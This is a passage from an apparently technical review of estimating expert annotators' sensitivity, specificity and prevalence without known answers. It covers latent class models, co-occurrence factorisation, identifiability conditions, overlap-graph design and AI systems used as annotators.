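More generally, Hui and Walter count the equations for R tests and S groups and find that S must be at least R / (2^(R−1) − 1). The minimum is therefore two groups for two tests and one group for three.

Hui and Walter tried the method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test. They used data on 555 people from a study in a school district in the southern United States and 1,322 people from a study at a sanatorium in Missouri. The estimated prevalence was 2.7% in the school district group and 71.7% in the sanatorium group. The Mantoux test missed an estimated 3.4% of cases and the Tine test 3.1%. The sanatorium study had also given both tests to 362 patients whose tuberculosis was confirmed by bacterial culture, and among them the Mantoux test missed 3.0% and the Tine test 3.3%. The estimates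 agree well with these figures, although the culture results can't be used to check the estimated false-positive rates. The agreement is a little surprising, because Hui and Walter recommend assuming independence for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test, and these were both skin tests.

For human experts, the doubtful assumption is that error rates stay the same across groups. Disease in a screening group tends to be at an earlier stage and harder to see. Suppose the hospital's specialists catch 90% of diseased retinas in the clinic group but only 80% in the screening group. The method then estimates a sensitivity of 0.91, a specificity of 0.79 and a screening prevalence of 7% instead of 10%. The fit is perfect, so the hospital could not detect the error from the tables.

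The method also needs a lot of data. *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity*, a simulation study for a planned trial of a test for tuberculosis in cattle, found that 50,000 samples from two populations of equal size would be enough to estimate a sensitivity of 70% to within about five percentage points.

### A third label on some items

When three specialists label the same photograph, there is a new quantity to measure. Code "diseased" as 1 and "healthy" as 0, subtract each specialist's rate mⱼ from their answers, multiply the three differences together and average over photographs. Call the result t, the third-order moment. Given the true class D, also coded as 1 or 0, specialist j's answer differs from mⱼ by sⱼ(D − π) on average. The three errors are independent, so t = s₁s₂s₃ times the average of (D − π)³. That average is π(1 − π)³ − (1 − π)π³, which simplifies to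 π(1 − π)(1 − 2π). Dividing by the three u values, which the pairs have already supplied, removes the skills:

g = t / (u₁u₂u₃) = (1 − 2π) / √(π(1 − π))

π = ½(1 − g / √(4 + g²))

In the example, t is 0.0288 and u₁u₂u₃ is 0.0330, so g is 0.873 and π is 0.30. Jaffe and colleagues derive the same relation and show that the error of the resulting estimates shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of items, the same rate as with an answer key.

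Third labels are needed only to estimate g, a single number for the whole panel. Because g depends only on the prevalence, it is the same for every trio of specialists, and Jaffe and colleagues fit it to all trios at once. The hospital could therefore give most photographs two labels, spread the third labels over whichever specialists are free, and still recover everyone's sensitivity and specificity. The number of photographs that need a third label requires a separate calculation, but it is probably not small, because the true explanation and the one with a prevalence of 0.40 differ by only 1.5 percentage points in how often all three specialists answer "diseased" (last column of the table).

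A third opinion on only the disputed photographs would also be enough, provided the third specialist's pairwise tables with the first two come from other, randomly chosen photographs. In the example, the third specialist would call 34% of the disputed photographs diseased if the prevalence is 0.30 and 45% if it is 0.40, a much wider gap. The hospital would have to fit the full likelihood, because a plain average over disputed photographs doesn't estimate t. It would also have to hide the first two specialists' answers from the third. Many adjudicators see those answers, which violates conditional independence.

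With exactly three labels per item, the model usually fits whether or not the errors are independent, because it has as many unknowns as the data have free frequencies. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* counts seven of each for three test results, which have eight possible patterns. In *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, Pepe and Janes (2005) applied the model to three hearing tests on 666 subjects whose true condition was known. It estimated the prevalence of hearing impairment at 54%, when it was 42%, and overestimated the accuracy of all three tests. It gave anyone with at least two positive results a probability of impairment of 0.78 or more. Classifying those people as impaired would have flagged 42% of the unimpaired subjects and missed 30% of the impaired ones. The subjects' true conditions showed that the tests' errors were related, which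 the test results alone could not have revealed. In the published version, *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), they conclude that the estimates have no basis when independence fails.

### Class specialists when there are two classes

The true prevalence must lie within every annotator's limits. An annotator who never calls a healthy retina diseased has a specificity of 1, so the true prevalence equals that annotator's upper limit. An annotator who never calls a diseased retina healthy has a sensitivity of 1, so the true prevalence equals that annotator's lower limit. If the panel includes one annotator of each kind, or one who makes neither error, only one prevalence is possible, and the hospital doesn't need to know which annotators these are.

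These are class specialists, annotators who almost never give a particular label to an item of another class. Imperfect ones narrow the range but don't reduce it to a single value. Suppose the panel also includes a reader with sensitivity 0.70 and specificity 0.98, and another with sensitivity 0.98 and specificity 0.70. The first lowers the upper limit from 0.62 to 0.34, and the second raises the lower limit from 0.23 to 0.28. The original three specialists' sensitivity must then lie between 0.86 and 0.92. A panel that mixes very cautious and very relaxed readers is therefore more informative than one in which everyone makes the same trade-off between sensitivity and specificity.

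### Several classes and the factorisation of co-occurrence tables

With K classes, a pair's co-occurrence table has K rows and K columns. Conditional independence gives each entry as a sum over the true classes, Σₖ πₖθᵢ(k, l)θⱼ(k, l′), where l and l′ are the two labels. Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues (2019), in *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences*, write this as a product of matrices:

Rᵢⱼ = AᵢDAⱼ′

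Here Aⱼ is annotator j's confusion matrix, transposed so that each column corresponds to a true class. D is a diagonal matrix of class prevalences, and the prime denotes the transpose. The task is to recover the factors Aⱼ and D from the products.

Let Hⱼ = AⱼD^½, so that Rᵢⱼ = HᵢHⱼ′. If Q is an orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection), replacing every Hⱼ with HⱼQ leaves all the tables unchanged. The new matrices also correspond to prevalences that add up to 1 and confusion matrices whose probabilities add up correctly, so only a negative entry can rule them out. Rotations in K dimensions have K(K − 1)/2 free angles, which leaves one undetermined number for two classes, three for three classes and six for four. The two-class result agrees with the count above. If every annotator sometimes makes every kind of error, all the entries are positive, and a small enough rotation keeps them positive.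 Pairwise tables alone can therefore determine the confusion matrices only if those matrices contain zeros, however many items the annotators share.

Specialists provide such zeros. Suppose one annotator says "severe" only when the disease really is severe. On the items this annotator calls severe, the other annotators' label frequencies show how they label severe cases. On items to which an annotator gives a less reliable label, the others' label frequencies are a weighted average over several true classes. Ibrahim and colleagues' fast algorithm, MultiSPA, uses this difference. For each annotator, it computes the label frequencies on the items to which each colleague gave each label, then picks out the K most extreme sets of frequencies. If each class has a specialist among the colleagues, these sets are the columns of the annotator's confusion matrix.

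The algorithm still returns estimates when there are no specialists. On the pairwise tables for the three identical specialists, it would estimate a sensitivity of 0.271 / 0.41 = 0.66 and a specificity of 0.451 / 0.59 = 0.76, because it treats each colleague's labels as correct. The true values are 0.90 and 0.80. Adding the two extra readers from the previous example would change the estimates to 0.86 and 0.79.

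### The sufficiently scattered condition

Exact specialists for every class are more than the theory requires. Each label of each annotator gives a row of K numbers, the probabilities of that label for items of class 1, class 2 and so on. A specialist's row has a single positive entry. We can treat the rows as points in K-dimensional space and consider all their weighted sums with non-negative weights, which form a cone. The rows are sufficiently scattered if

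- their cone contains the round cone of all points x with x₁ + … + x_K ≥ √(K − 1)‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is the length of x, and
- it fits inside no rotated copy of the region of non-negative points, apart from those that only reorder the classes.

The round cone just touches each face of the non-negative region, where one coordinate is zero. So for every class, there must be a label that some annotator never gives to items of that class.

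With two classes, the first requirement covers all points with x₁ + x₂ ≥ ‖x‖. Squaring both sides gives 2x₁x₂ ≥ 0, so the round cone is the entire non-negative quadrant, and the rows must include a point on each axis. This means one annotator must have no false positives and another must have no false negatives, the same condition that narrowed the range of prevalences to a single value. The theorems about pairwise tables are consistent with the counting argument because they assume that such annotators exist, and these annotators determine the missing number.

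The condition is easier to meet with three classes, where nobody has to be an exact specialist. Suppose the hospital grades retinas as healthy, mild or severe, and the grades are equally common. The rows are sufficiently scattered if each label has a suitable pair of annotators. For "mild", one of the pair never gives the label to severe retinas and gives it to healthy ones less than half as often as to mild ones, and the other does the same with healthy and severe swapped. If the experts are never off by more than one grade, the pair for "healthy" must include an exact specialist, because one of the two must never call a mild retina healthy. The same goes for "severe". With or without an exact specialist, the pattern requires some error rates to be exactly zero, which the labels can't confirm.

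The main theorem in Ibrahim and colleagues' 2019 paper requires every confusion matrix to be invertible, so no class's row of label probabilities can be a linear combination of the other classes' rows. It also requires two separate groups of annotators, each sufficiently scattered on its own. Every member of the first group must share items with every member of the second, and every annotator outside the groups must share items with at least one member. Under these conditions, the pairwise tables determine all the confusion matrices and the prevalences, except for the order of the classes.

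Ibrahim and Fu (2021), in *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, call the need for two groups restrictive and remove it. Tables between two groups form a bipartite overlap graph, as when juniors are paired only with seniors. These tables leave K(K − 1) numbers undetermined, twice as many as when everyone shares items, so each group needs its own specialists. Ibrahim and Fu also use the tables within each group, which makes one set of specialists spread over the entire panel enough.

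Both papers argue that a larger panel is more likely to include the annotators their proofs require. In the 2019 paper, the number of annotators that guarantees a near-specialist for each of the K classes grows as ε^(−2(K−1)), where ε is the permitted distance from a perfect specialist. With four classes, halving ε multiplies this number by 64, while the corresponding factor for the scattered condition is only 4. These proofs treat annotators' rows as random draws from all possible rows, which is optimistic for experts who went through the same training.

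### Filling in missing tables

Ibrahim and Fu's theorem needs a table for every pair of annotators, and also a table for each annotator paired with themselves. That last table describes what would happen if an annotator labelled the same items twice with fresh, independent errors, so nobody can observe it. Both kinds can be calculated from other tables. If annotators m and n share no items, but m shares items with r, r with q, and q with n, then

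Rₘₙ = Rₘᵣ(R_qr)⁻¹R_qn

Substituting R = ADA′ into the right-hand side cancels the factors for r and q, leaving AₘDAₙ′. Setting n = m gives the unobservable table AₘDAₘ′ from a triangle of annotators. This is the matrix version of the triangle formula for skills.

Dividing by a matrix is possible only if it is invertible, so an intermediary who can't tell mild disease from severe disease breaks the chain, and one who can barely tell them apart magnifies the sampling errors. Ibrahim and Fu's error bound grows as the tables get closer to being non-invertible, and it shrinks with the square root of the number of shared items. If the organisers control the assignments, Ibrahim and Fu suggest choosing two annotators to share items with everyone, which guarantees a chain for each missing pair. Otherwise, a second method fits all the observed tables together and gives less weight to those that fit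 badly, which are often the ones based on few items.

The calculation helps less when the overlap is very sparse. Ibrahim and Fu examined four datasets from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks:

| Dataset | Annotators | Pairs without a table | Still missing after the calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluebird | 39 | 2.5% | 0% |
| Dog | 52 | 14.0% | 11.3% |
| RTE | 164 | 90.7% | 50.2% |
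| TREC | 762 | 96.6% | 92.2% |

### Three-label methods and newer theorems

With more than two classes, the third label does more than supply the prevalence, because it also removes the need for specialists. Take three annotators who label the same items, and let T be the co-occurrence table of the first two that counts only the items to which the third gives a certain label l. The factorisation becomes T = A₁DΛA₂′, where the diagonal matrix Λ contains the third annotator's probabilities of giving label l to each class. Dividing by the ordinary table of the first two gives

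TR₁₂⁻¹ = A₁ΛA₁⁻¹

A matrix of this form has the entries of Λ as its eigenvalues and the columns of A₁ as its eigenvectors, and standard software can compute both. In the retina example, the eigenvalues of TR₁₂⁻¹ add up to 1.10 and multiply to 0.18, so they are 0.9 and 0.2. The third specialist therefore calls a diseased retina diseased with probability 0.9 and a healthy one diseased with probability 0.2. The argument requires invertible confusion matrices and a third annotator whose probability of giving label l is different for every class. It does not require any entries of the confusion matrices to be zero.

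A theorem by Kruskal allows even weaker annotators, as Ibrahim and colleagues explain in their 2024 review. Each confusion matrix gets a score, the largest r for which every set of r of its class distributions is linearly independent. Three annotators suffice if their scores add up to at least 2K + 2, where K is the number of classes. With four classes, scores of 4, 4 and 2 are enough, so the third annotator only needs a different response distribution for each class.

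In practice, few trios of annotators share many items. In *Spectral Methods Meet EM* (2014), Zhang, Chen, Zhou and Jordan therefore divided the annotators into three groups and compared the groups' average answers, so no particular trio has to label many of the same items. They use the result as the starting guess for EM. Jaffe and colleagues note that the method assumes the annotators in each group are better than guessing on average. The hospital would still need photographs with three labels, one from each group. Ibrahim and colleagues estimate in the 2019 paper that a three-way table needs at least about K times as many jointly labelled items as a pairwise table for the same accuracy. The hospital therefore has to choose between buying more labels per item and trusting that the panel contains specialists.

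Splitting a problem with several classes into two-class problems doesn't avoid this choice. Jaffe and colleagues asked, for each set of classes, whether an item belongs to the set. They proved that the rates and covariances from all such splits together still don't determine the full confusion matrices. With third-order moments, the splits do recover each class's prevalence and the rate of correct labels, but this requires errors to remain independent after several classes have been merged. If mild and severe disease are merged, for example, all the specialists will tend to miss the mild cases, so their errors within the merged class will be correlated.

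An identifiability proof also doesn't guarantee a workable algorithm. The 2024 review by Ibrahim and colleagues points out that fitting either the three-way or the pairwise tables directly is computationally intractable in the worst case. Zhang and co-authors' method and MultiSPA avoid this problem, but each depends on its own assumptions about the annotators.

*InstanT* (2023), a paper on training classifiers with few labels, uses Kruskal's theorem to show that three informative labels are sufficient and necessary to identify the error rates for an item, where "informative" means that the confusion matrix is invertible. Three are necessary only if nothing else is known. Two labels per item are enough with Hui and Walter's two groups or Ibrahim and Fu's specialists, because each adds an assumption. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023) does not require invertible matrices,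 but it needs more labels per item and assumes that all the labels on an item are independent draws from the same distribution.

The most recent result is from *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026), which studies how to check whether a classifier's stated probabilities are accurate when the only available labels are unreliable. It shows that with two classes and at least three informative annotators, maximum likelihood can estimate the prevalence and every annotator's error rates from the annotators' answers alone, without using the classifier's scores to group the items.

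## Calculations of how many shared items are needed and who should share them

If two specialists with skills of 0.8 and 0.6 label the same 100 photographs, they should agree on 74, but chance alone could easily make it 70 or 78. This error carries over to their estimated accuracies, so a design that would work with unlimited photographs can be useless with a few hundred.

### From agreement rates to accuracies

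Write c for the product of two skills, which the hospital estimates as the agreement rate minus the disagreement rate. Each shared photograph contributes +1 or −1, with average c, so over N shared photographs the estimate has variance (1 − c²) / N. With skills of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 and 100 shared photographs per pair, the three products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, each with a standard error of 0.09 or 0.10. (About two thirds of estimates fall within one standard error of the truth.)

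The triangle formula multiplies two of these products, divides by the third and takes the square root. When errors are small and independent, the squares of the relative errors add up, and the square root then halves the total relative error:

(relative error of s₁)² = ¼ [(1 − c₁₂²) / (N c₁₂²) + (1 − c₁₃²) / (N c₁₃²) + (1 − c₂₃²) / (N c₂₃²)]

The relative errors of the products are 18%, 30% and 40%, which give a relative error of 27% for the skill. For a skill of 0.8, that is an error of 0.21, or 11 percentage points on an accuracy of 90%. The formula would return a skill above 1 in about one sample in five. The best specialist labels 200 photographs in this design, and an answer key for those photographs would give that specialist's accuracy with a standard error of 2 percentage points. To reach the same standard error without a key, each pair of specialists would have to share about 2,850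 photographs.

Most of the error comes from 0.24, the product for the two weaker specialists. If all three specialists were 90% accurate, 100 shared photographs per pair would give a standard error of 4.2 points. How precisely we can measure an expert's accuracy therefore depends heavily on who else is on the panel.

Bonald and Combes prove a minimax bound on the number of items each pair of annotators must share, which even the best possible method needs in the worst case. The bound depends on the geometric mean of the skills of each annotator's two most skilled colleagues, and a is the smallest such mean on the panel. Estimating every skill to within ε requires each pair to share a number of items that grows as 1 / (a⁴ε²) when a is small. In their worst case, a perfect annotator has only two informative colleagues, both with skill a. To measure the perfect annotator's skill with a standard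 error of 0.1, the triangle formula needs 525 shared items per pair if a is 0.5 and 7,125 if a is 0.25. Their triangle method matches the bound except for a constant and a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of annotators.

A separate part of the bound concerns the signs of the skills, which are hard to determine when the skills nearly cancel out. Bonald and Combes put the boundary at a total skill of about the square root of the number of annotators. Twelve specialists with skill 0.8 each have a total of 9.6, well above the square root of 12 (about 3.5), so the hospital should be able to determine the signs.

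### What the signless Laplacian measures

With more than three experts, each skill appears in many products, and the best estimate combines them all. Taking logarithms makes this easier to analyse, because the logarithm of sᵢsⱼ is log sᵢ + log sⱼ. Suppose the estimates of the log-skills are wrong by small amounts xᵢ. The predicted product for a pair then changes in proportion to xᵢ + xⱼ, and the more photographs the pair shares, the easier it is to notice the change. For experts of similar skill, the total evidence against the wrong estimates is proportional to

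Σ Nᵢⱼ(xᵢ + xⱼ)²

where the sum runs over pairs and Nᵢⱼ is the number of photographs a pair shares. The matrix behind this sum is the signless Laplacian. It has Nᵢⱼ in row i and column j, and each diagonal entry is the total number of comparisons that expert takes part in. Its smallest eigenvalue is the lowest value the sum can take when the squares of the xᵢ add up to 1, so it measures how visible the best-hidden error is.

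In a bipartite component, rescaling the two groups in opposite directions produces an error that can't be detected, because xᵢ + xⱼ is zero for every pair that shares items. The smallest eigenvalue is then zero. An odd cycle makes it positive, though it may still be close to zero. Ma and colleagues cite a result that it is at least 1/W³ for a connected graph of W annotators with an odd cycle and all weights set to 1.

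They use this eigenvalue, λ, to bound the error with finite data. Let κ be a lower limit on the skills, N the number of items shared by the pair that shares fewest, B the largest number of comparisons any annotator takes part in, and Δ the largest error in any observed product. If Δ is small enough, the square root of the summed squared errors in the skills is at most

√W · B · Δ / (κ²λN)

They add that, with high probability, Δ is no more than a logarithmic factor divided by √N. The bound shows which features of a graph matter, but it is far too loose for planning. Suppose the hospital divides 600 photographs evenly among all 66 pairs of its twelve specialists, whose skills are at least 0.8. At 95% confidence the bound is about 15, although the error on this measure can't exceed 3.5 for twelve skills between 0 and 1. Guaranteeing a typical error of 0.1 per skill would take about 1.2 million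 photographs, whereas the variance calculation below gives a standard error of about 0.1 with 600.

### Twelve experts, 600 items and two labels each

If all the specialists have the same skill s, the variance of each specialist's estimated accuracy is (1 − s⁴) / (4s²) times that specialist's diagonal entry in the inverse of the signless Laplacian. This is a large-sample formula, so it somewhat understates the variance when there are few photographs. The table applies it to several designs, each with 1,200 labels, assuming that every specialist is right 90% of the time.

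| Design | Pairs that share photographs | Photographs per pair | Smallest eigenvalue | Standard error of accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 66 | about 9 | 91 | 4.9 |
| Four separate triangles | 12 | 50 | 50 | 5.9 |
| Two experts who link the others | 21 | about 29 | 8.3 | 4.9 for the two, 7.8 for the rest |
| Ring with a chord straight across | 13 | about 46 | 7.3 | 7.1 to 9.4 |
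| Ring with a chord that closes a triangle | 13 | about 46 | 3.7 | 5.8 to 11.7 |
| Ring of twelve | 12 | 50 | 0 | no limit |

The ring fails because it is an even cycle. Adding a single chord that closes a triangle makes every skill identifiable, but the estimates for specialists far from the triangle are poor because each step along the ring adds sampling error. A chord straight across the ring is better because it creates two cycles of seven and leaves nobody more than three steps from an end of the chord.

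If the specialists are equally skilled and each labels 100 photographs, no arrangement of double labels has a lower average variance than sharing photographs equally among all pairs. The eigenvalues always add up to 1,200 and one of them is always 200, so the average variance is smallest when the other eleven are equal, as they are here. Each pair shares only nine photographs, which give very little information about that pair, and a single triangle with nine photographs on each side would give a standard error of 14 points. But each specialist belongs to 55 triangles, and the errors largely average out.

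This is the simplest balanced incomplete block design, a plan in which no item goes to everyone but every pair of experts shares the same number of items. The hospital can give each pair nine photographs, which uses 594, and give one of the last six to each of six pairs that have no member in common, so that everyone labels exactly 100. Ibrahim and colleagues recommended in 2019 that every pair of annotators share some items, but their reason was that this guarantees everyone a comparison with the best annotator, whoever that is.

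The four triangles are nearly as precise as the all-pairs design, and they are easier to schedule if the specialists work in teams. However, if one member guesses, the accuracy of the other two cannot be measured, and if a whole team misunderstood the instructions, the error would not show up in the shared photographs.

Ibrahim and Fu suggest having two experts link the others to fill in missing co-occurrence tables. Those two have to label 314 photographs each while everyone else labels 57, so this arrangement suits a panel with two full-time members. It also depends on how well those two label. In Ibrahim and Fu's guarantee, the number of shared items required grows with the inverse fourth power of the tables' smallest singular value, which measures how close the tables are to being non-invertible. For two-class annotators with equal error rates, lowering everyone's accuracy from 90% to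 70% would multiply that number by 256. The variance formula gives a factor of only about 7 for the same change, so this guarantee is also very cautious.

Even the best design with 600 photographs leaves a standard error of about 7 points on the difference between two specialists' accuracies, so the hospital can't reliably tell a specialist who is 90% accurate from one who is 85% accurate. It would need about 3,600 photographs to measure each accuracy to within 2 points, and about 24,000 if the specialists were right only 70% of the time.

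Software can defeat a good design by ignoring pairs of annotators who share few items. *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (2025) describes a tool that draws the overlap graph and lets the user set a minimum overlap for comparing two annotators. With a minimum of 15, it would ignore every pair in the all-pairs design. The tool also bases reliability partly on an annotator's average agreement with others, which depends on their skill as well as the annotator's own. A specialist with skill 0.8 who shares photographs only with someone of skill 0.4 agrees on 66% of them, while one with skill 0.6 who shares only with someone of skill 0.8 agrees on 74%.

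### Giving some items a third label

Adding a third specialist's label to a photograph raises the number of pairwise comparisons from one to three. In the triangle with skills of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, the hospital needs 600 labels to give each pair its own batch of 100 photographs. If all three specialists label the same 100 photographs, each pair still shares 100, but the hospital needs only 300 labels. The standard error for the best specialist also falls from 11 points to 8, because the errors in the three products are now correlated and partly cancel in the formula.

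For the panel of twelve, 1,200 labels are enough to give 400 photographs three labels each, but the other 200 photographs get none. A set of 44 trios of specialists can include every pair exactly twice, so this design can also be balanced. The standard error falls from 4.9 points to 3.5, close to the 3.0 that an answer key for 100 photographs per specialist would give.

If every photograph needs a label, the hospital can move labels from some photographs to others. Suppose 300 get three labels and 300 get one. The standard error is then 4.1 points, and more of the final answers are correct. With equally accurate specialists, a second label doesn't improve the best guess, so two labels on every photograph give 90% correct answers. A majority of three is right 97.2% of the time, so the mixed design gets 93.6% right on average. However, the hospital can't use disagreements to identify doubtful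 answers among the 300 photographs with single labels. Giving 100 photographs three labels, 400 two and 100 one reduces the standard error only to 4.6 points.

Triple labels matter more when sensitivity and specificity differ, because they can determine the prevalence when pairs can't. For the three specialists with sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.80, the share of photographs that all three call diseased is almost the same under the true prevalence of 30% and the rival value of 40%. The share with exactly two votes for disease differs more, at 14.0% and 18.6%. If we use all the voting patterns and treat the pairwise tables as known exactly, the standard error of the prevalence is about 0.57 / √N for N photographs with three labels. With 300 photographs, that is 3.3 points, which corresponds to an error of about 3.9 points in sensitivity. The true errors would be larger, because a few hundred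 photographs don't determine the pairwise tables exactly.

### Random assignment

A hospital with a stable panel can plan which specialists label the same photographs, but a crowdsourcing platform usually can't plan this for its workers. Karger, Oh and Shah (2011), in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, therefore studied random regular assignment, in which every item gets ℓ labels and every worker labels r items. They create ℓ slots for each item and r for each worker and match the slots at random. This works well for large crowds, but with twelve specialists it would assign about 50 of the 600 photographs to the same specialist twice, and the hospital would have to redraw those. Each pair of specialists would then share about nine photographs, give or take three, which is close to the balanced design.

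They prove that their method works well when (ℓ − 1)(r − 1)q² is greater than 1, where q is the average squared skill of the crowd. Below that threshold, they found that it does no better than a majority vote and that other methods, including EM, behave similarly. With two labels per item (ℓ = 2) and 100 items per expert (r = 100), the threshold is q = 0.10, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 66%. If the hospital instead spread the same 1,200 labels over 120 specialists with ten photographs each, the specialists would need an accuracy of about 79% to reach the threshold. Experts' skill is therefore easier to estimate when a few experts each label many items than when many experts each label a few.

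However, learning more about the experts can't make up for having too few labels per item. Karger and colleagues consider a crowd in which some workers are perfect and the rest guess. If 64% are perfect, q is 0.64, the same as for the hospital. With two labels per item, 13% of items go to two guessers, and half of those end up wrong. The error rate is therefore at least 6.5%, even for someone who knows exactly who is guessing. They also prove that, in the worst case, neither irregular designs nor choosing later assignments based on earlier answers brings a significant gain. But the result about adaptive assignment assumes that workers never return, so it doesn't apply to a hospital, which can identify its best specialists and send them more photographs.

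### An annotator who labels everything

An AI system under evaluation can label every photograph at almost no cost. If each photograph also goes to one specialist, the overlap graph is a star with the system at its centre, so it has no odd cycle. If the system is right 95% of the time and the specialists 90%, they agree on 86% of photographs, which is consistent with any accuracy from 86% to 100% for the system. Labelling more photographs this way does not narrow that range.

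If two specialists label every photograph, each photograph allows a three-way comparison between them and the system. With 600 photographs, the standard error of the system's estimated accuracy is then 1.1 percentage points, compared with 0.9 if all the correct answers were known. The standard error of the specialists' estimated accuracies also falls, from 4.9 points to 3.3. If the hospital can afford only 600 specialist labels, it should get two for each of 300 photographs, which gives a standard error of 1.6 points for the system, compared with 2.3 for one label on each of 400 photographs and two on each of another 100. All these figures assume that the system's errors are independent of the specialists' errors, which is doubtful if the system was trained on labels from similar people.

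An annotator of this kind can also make a design work that would otherwise fail. Suppose six people work in three separate pairs, each pair labels 30 items, and an AI judge labels all 90. The pairs' labels alone could not determine anyone's accuracy, but the judge gives each pair a third annotator who labels the same items, which makes the accuracies possible to estimate. If people agree with each other on 89% of items and with the judge on 87%, and the six people are equally accurate, the two-class one-coin model implies an accuracy of about 94% for the people and 92% for the judge. With only 90 items, the judge's figure would have a standard error of about 3 points, too large to show whether the judge or the people are more accurate. A separate estimate for each person would be off by about 5 points.

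Recent work on labelling budgets helps to decide which items an expert should label, but not which experts should share items. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) calculates how often to pay for an expensive rater when a cheap AI rater has already scored every item. If the cheap rater's squared error is large enough relative to the variance of the expensive rater's scores, it is best to use the expensive rater every time. This method treats the expensive rater's label as the target, so it would penalise an AI system for correcting an expert's mistake. *Optimal Expert Annotation for Evaluating Sequential Decision Policies from Text Records* (2026) finds that, in the simplest case, the probability of requesting a label at each stage of a record should be proportional to the standard deviation of what that label would contribute to the score.

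### Hard items sent to particular experts

All of these calculations assume that every pair shares a similar mix of photographs, but hospitals often send difficult cases to particular people. Suppose three equally good specialists are right on 95% of easy photographs and 75% of hard ones. The first two share easy photographs with each other, while the third receives only hard photographs and shares some with each of the others. The products are 0.81 for the first pair and 0.25 for the other two pairs. The triangle formula then gives the first two specialists an accuracy of 95% and the third an accuracy of 64%. The third specialist's estimate is below the actual 75% on hard photographs because the formula assumes that the other two are as accurate on hard photographs as on easy ones.

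If the third specialist instead shares easy photographs with the other two, who share hard ones with each other, the formula gives the third a skill of 1.62. This impossible value is a useful warning, but software that limits skills to 1 would report a perfect specialist. More photographs would not remove either error.

Random assignment gives every pair of specialists the same mix of easy and hard photographs. In this example it would produce an estimate of 86%, slightly above the true average of 85%, because specialists who share a hard photograph tend to fail together. If some routing is unavoidable, the hospital can record the reason for it and estimate accuracies separately for each kind of photograph. Each kind then needs its own odd cycle, so the separate estimates would fail in this example, where the easy photographs link only two specialists.

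*Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) proves a similar result for scoring AI models. If items get steadily harder and one model has been tested on more of them than another, comparing the two models' average scores is biased. The paper also shows that the difference between two models' scores has the smallest variance when they share as many items as possible, because a shared item's difficulty cancels out. The same reasoning applies when a hospital tests two specialists against an answer key.

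Sending only disputed photographs to a third specialist is another form of non-random routing. With two classes, the third specialist must agree with exactly one of the first two, so their agreement rate with the first two averages 50% on these photographs, regardless of skill. Skill products computed from these rates would make the third specialist seem to be guessing. Fitting the full likelihood to all the photographs avoids this problem if the third specialist doesn't see the first two labels.

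### Relabelling old items or labelling new ones

To estimate the experts' accuracies, the hospital has to relabel photographs, and three labels on fewer photographs are better than two on more. But for estimating an average, such as a system's mean score, rating new items is usually better than rating the same items again. Suppose scores vary between items with variance v and repeated ratings of one item vary with variance w. A budget of B ratings, with K on each item, gives the average a variance of (Kv + w) / B, which is lowest when K is 1. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* proves the same point. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) also found, using real ratings, that rankings of systems were consistently more stable with one rating on each of n documents than with two on each of n/2.

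*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reaches the opposite conclusion. In its simulations, based on seven real datasets, spending a fixed budget on as many as 100 responses per item could make comparisons between AI models more reproducible. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), the best number of responses per item for some measures was 100 or 40, depending on how the simulation resampled the data. The results probably conflict because these studies include measures of how well a model matches the whole distribution of people's responses, and one response gives little information about a distribution. The case for so many responses is much weaker if each item has a single right answer, as a retina does.

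The hospital may instead want as many correct labels as possible. With equally common classes, a first label from a specialist with 90% accuracy raises the chance of a correct answer from 50% to 90%. A third label gives the same gain when the first two disagree, because they cancel out. But the hospital has to buy second labels to find these disagreements, which occur on only 18% of photographs. Checking a photograph that already has one label therefore takes 1.18 further labels on average, and raises the chance of a correct answer from 90% to 97.2%.

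Whether relabelling is worthwhile depends on how harmful mistakes are. Suppose a correct label is worth 1, a wrong one is worth −h, and an unlabelled photograph is worth nothing. Labelling a new photograph is then worth 0.9 − 0.1h, and checking an old label is worth 0.072(1 + h) / 1.18. Checking is better when h is above about 5.2, or about 1.8 if the specialists are right only 70% of the time. Relabelling is therefore more likely to be worthwhile for medical records, where mistakes do more harm, than for a large set of ordinary pictures. A classifier trained on the labels can change this balance by providing a second opinion on items that have only one label.

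*SemEval-2026 Task 4* (2026), a competition on judging how similar stories are, used this kind of checking. Its organisers collected two labels on each of 1,237 comparisons, and the annotators disagreed on 406. Third annotators settled the disputes. Because the organisers assumed that all annotators were equally accurate, they had only one accuracy to estimate and didn't need an odd cycle. They estimated it at 78%, which implies that a label is right almost 92% of the time when the first two annotators agree and 78% of the time when a third has to decide. Their estimate for all the released data is 89%, which they call an upper bound because comparisons vary in difficulty and annotators vary in skill.

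## Simulations and benchmarks in which the right answers are known

The precision formulas are accurate only when there are many photographs, and they assume that specialists' errors are independent. Simulations can check the first limitation. A researcher chooses the true classes and the specialists' skills, generates labels from them and counts a method's mistakes. The labels usually come from the Dawid–Skene model or a close variant, which makes the errors independent, so these simulations don't test the independence assumption. Benchmarks that combine real labels with known answers also test that assumption, but mostly on questions easy enough to have undisputed answers.

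### Eleven workers on a clique, a star and a ring

Ma and colleagues simulated eleven workers on two-class tasks with three overlap graphs. In the clique, every pair of workers shared tasks. In the star, a central worker shared tasks with everyone else, and an extra edge created an odd cycle. In the ring, each worker shared tasks with two neighbours. The workers' skills were evenly spread from −0.3 to 0.8, and the number of tasks ranged from 11 to 330.

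The error of Ma and colleagues' gradient descent method fell as tasks were added. Of the six other methods they tried, the closest was EM with the starting guess that Zhang and co-authors compute from three groups of annotators. This version of EM did much worse on sparse graphs such as the ring. Ma and colleagues attribute this to its need for three labels per task, which no task can have in a ring of eleven.

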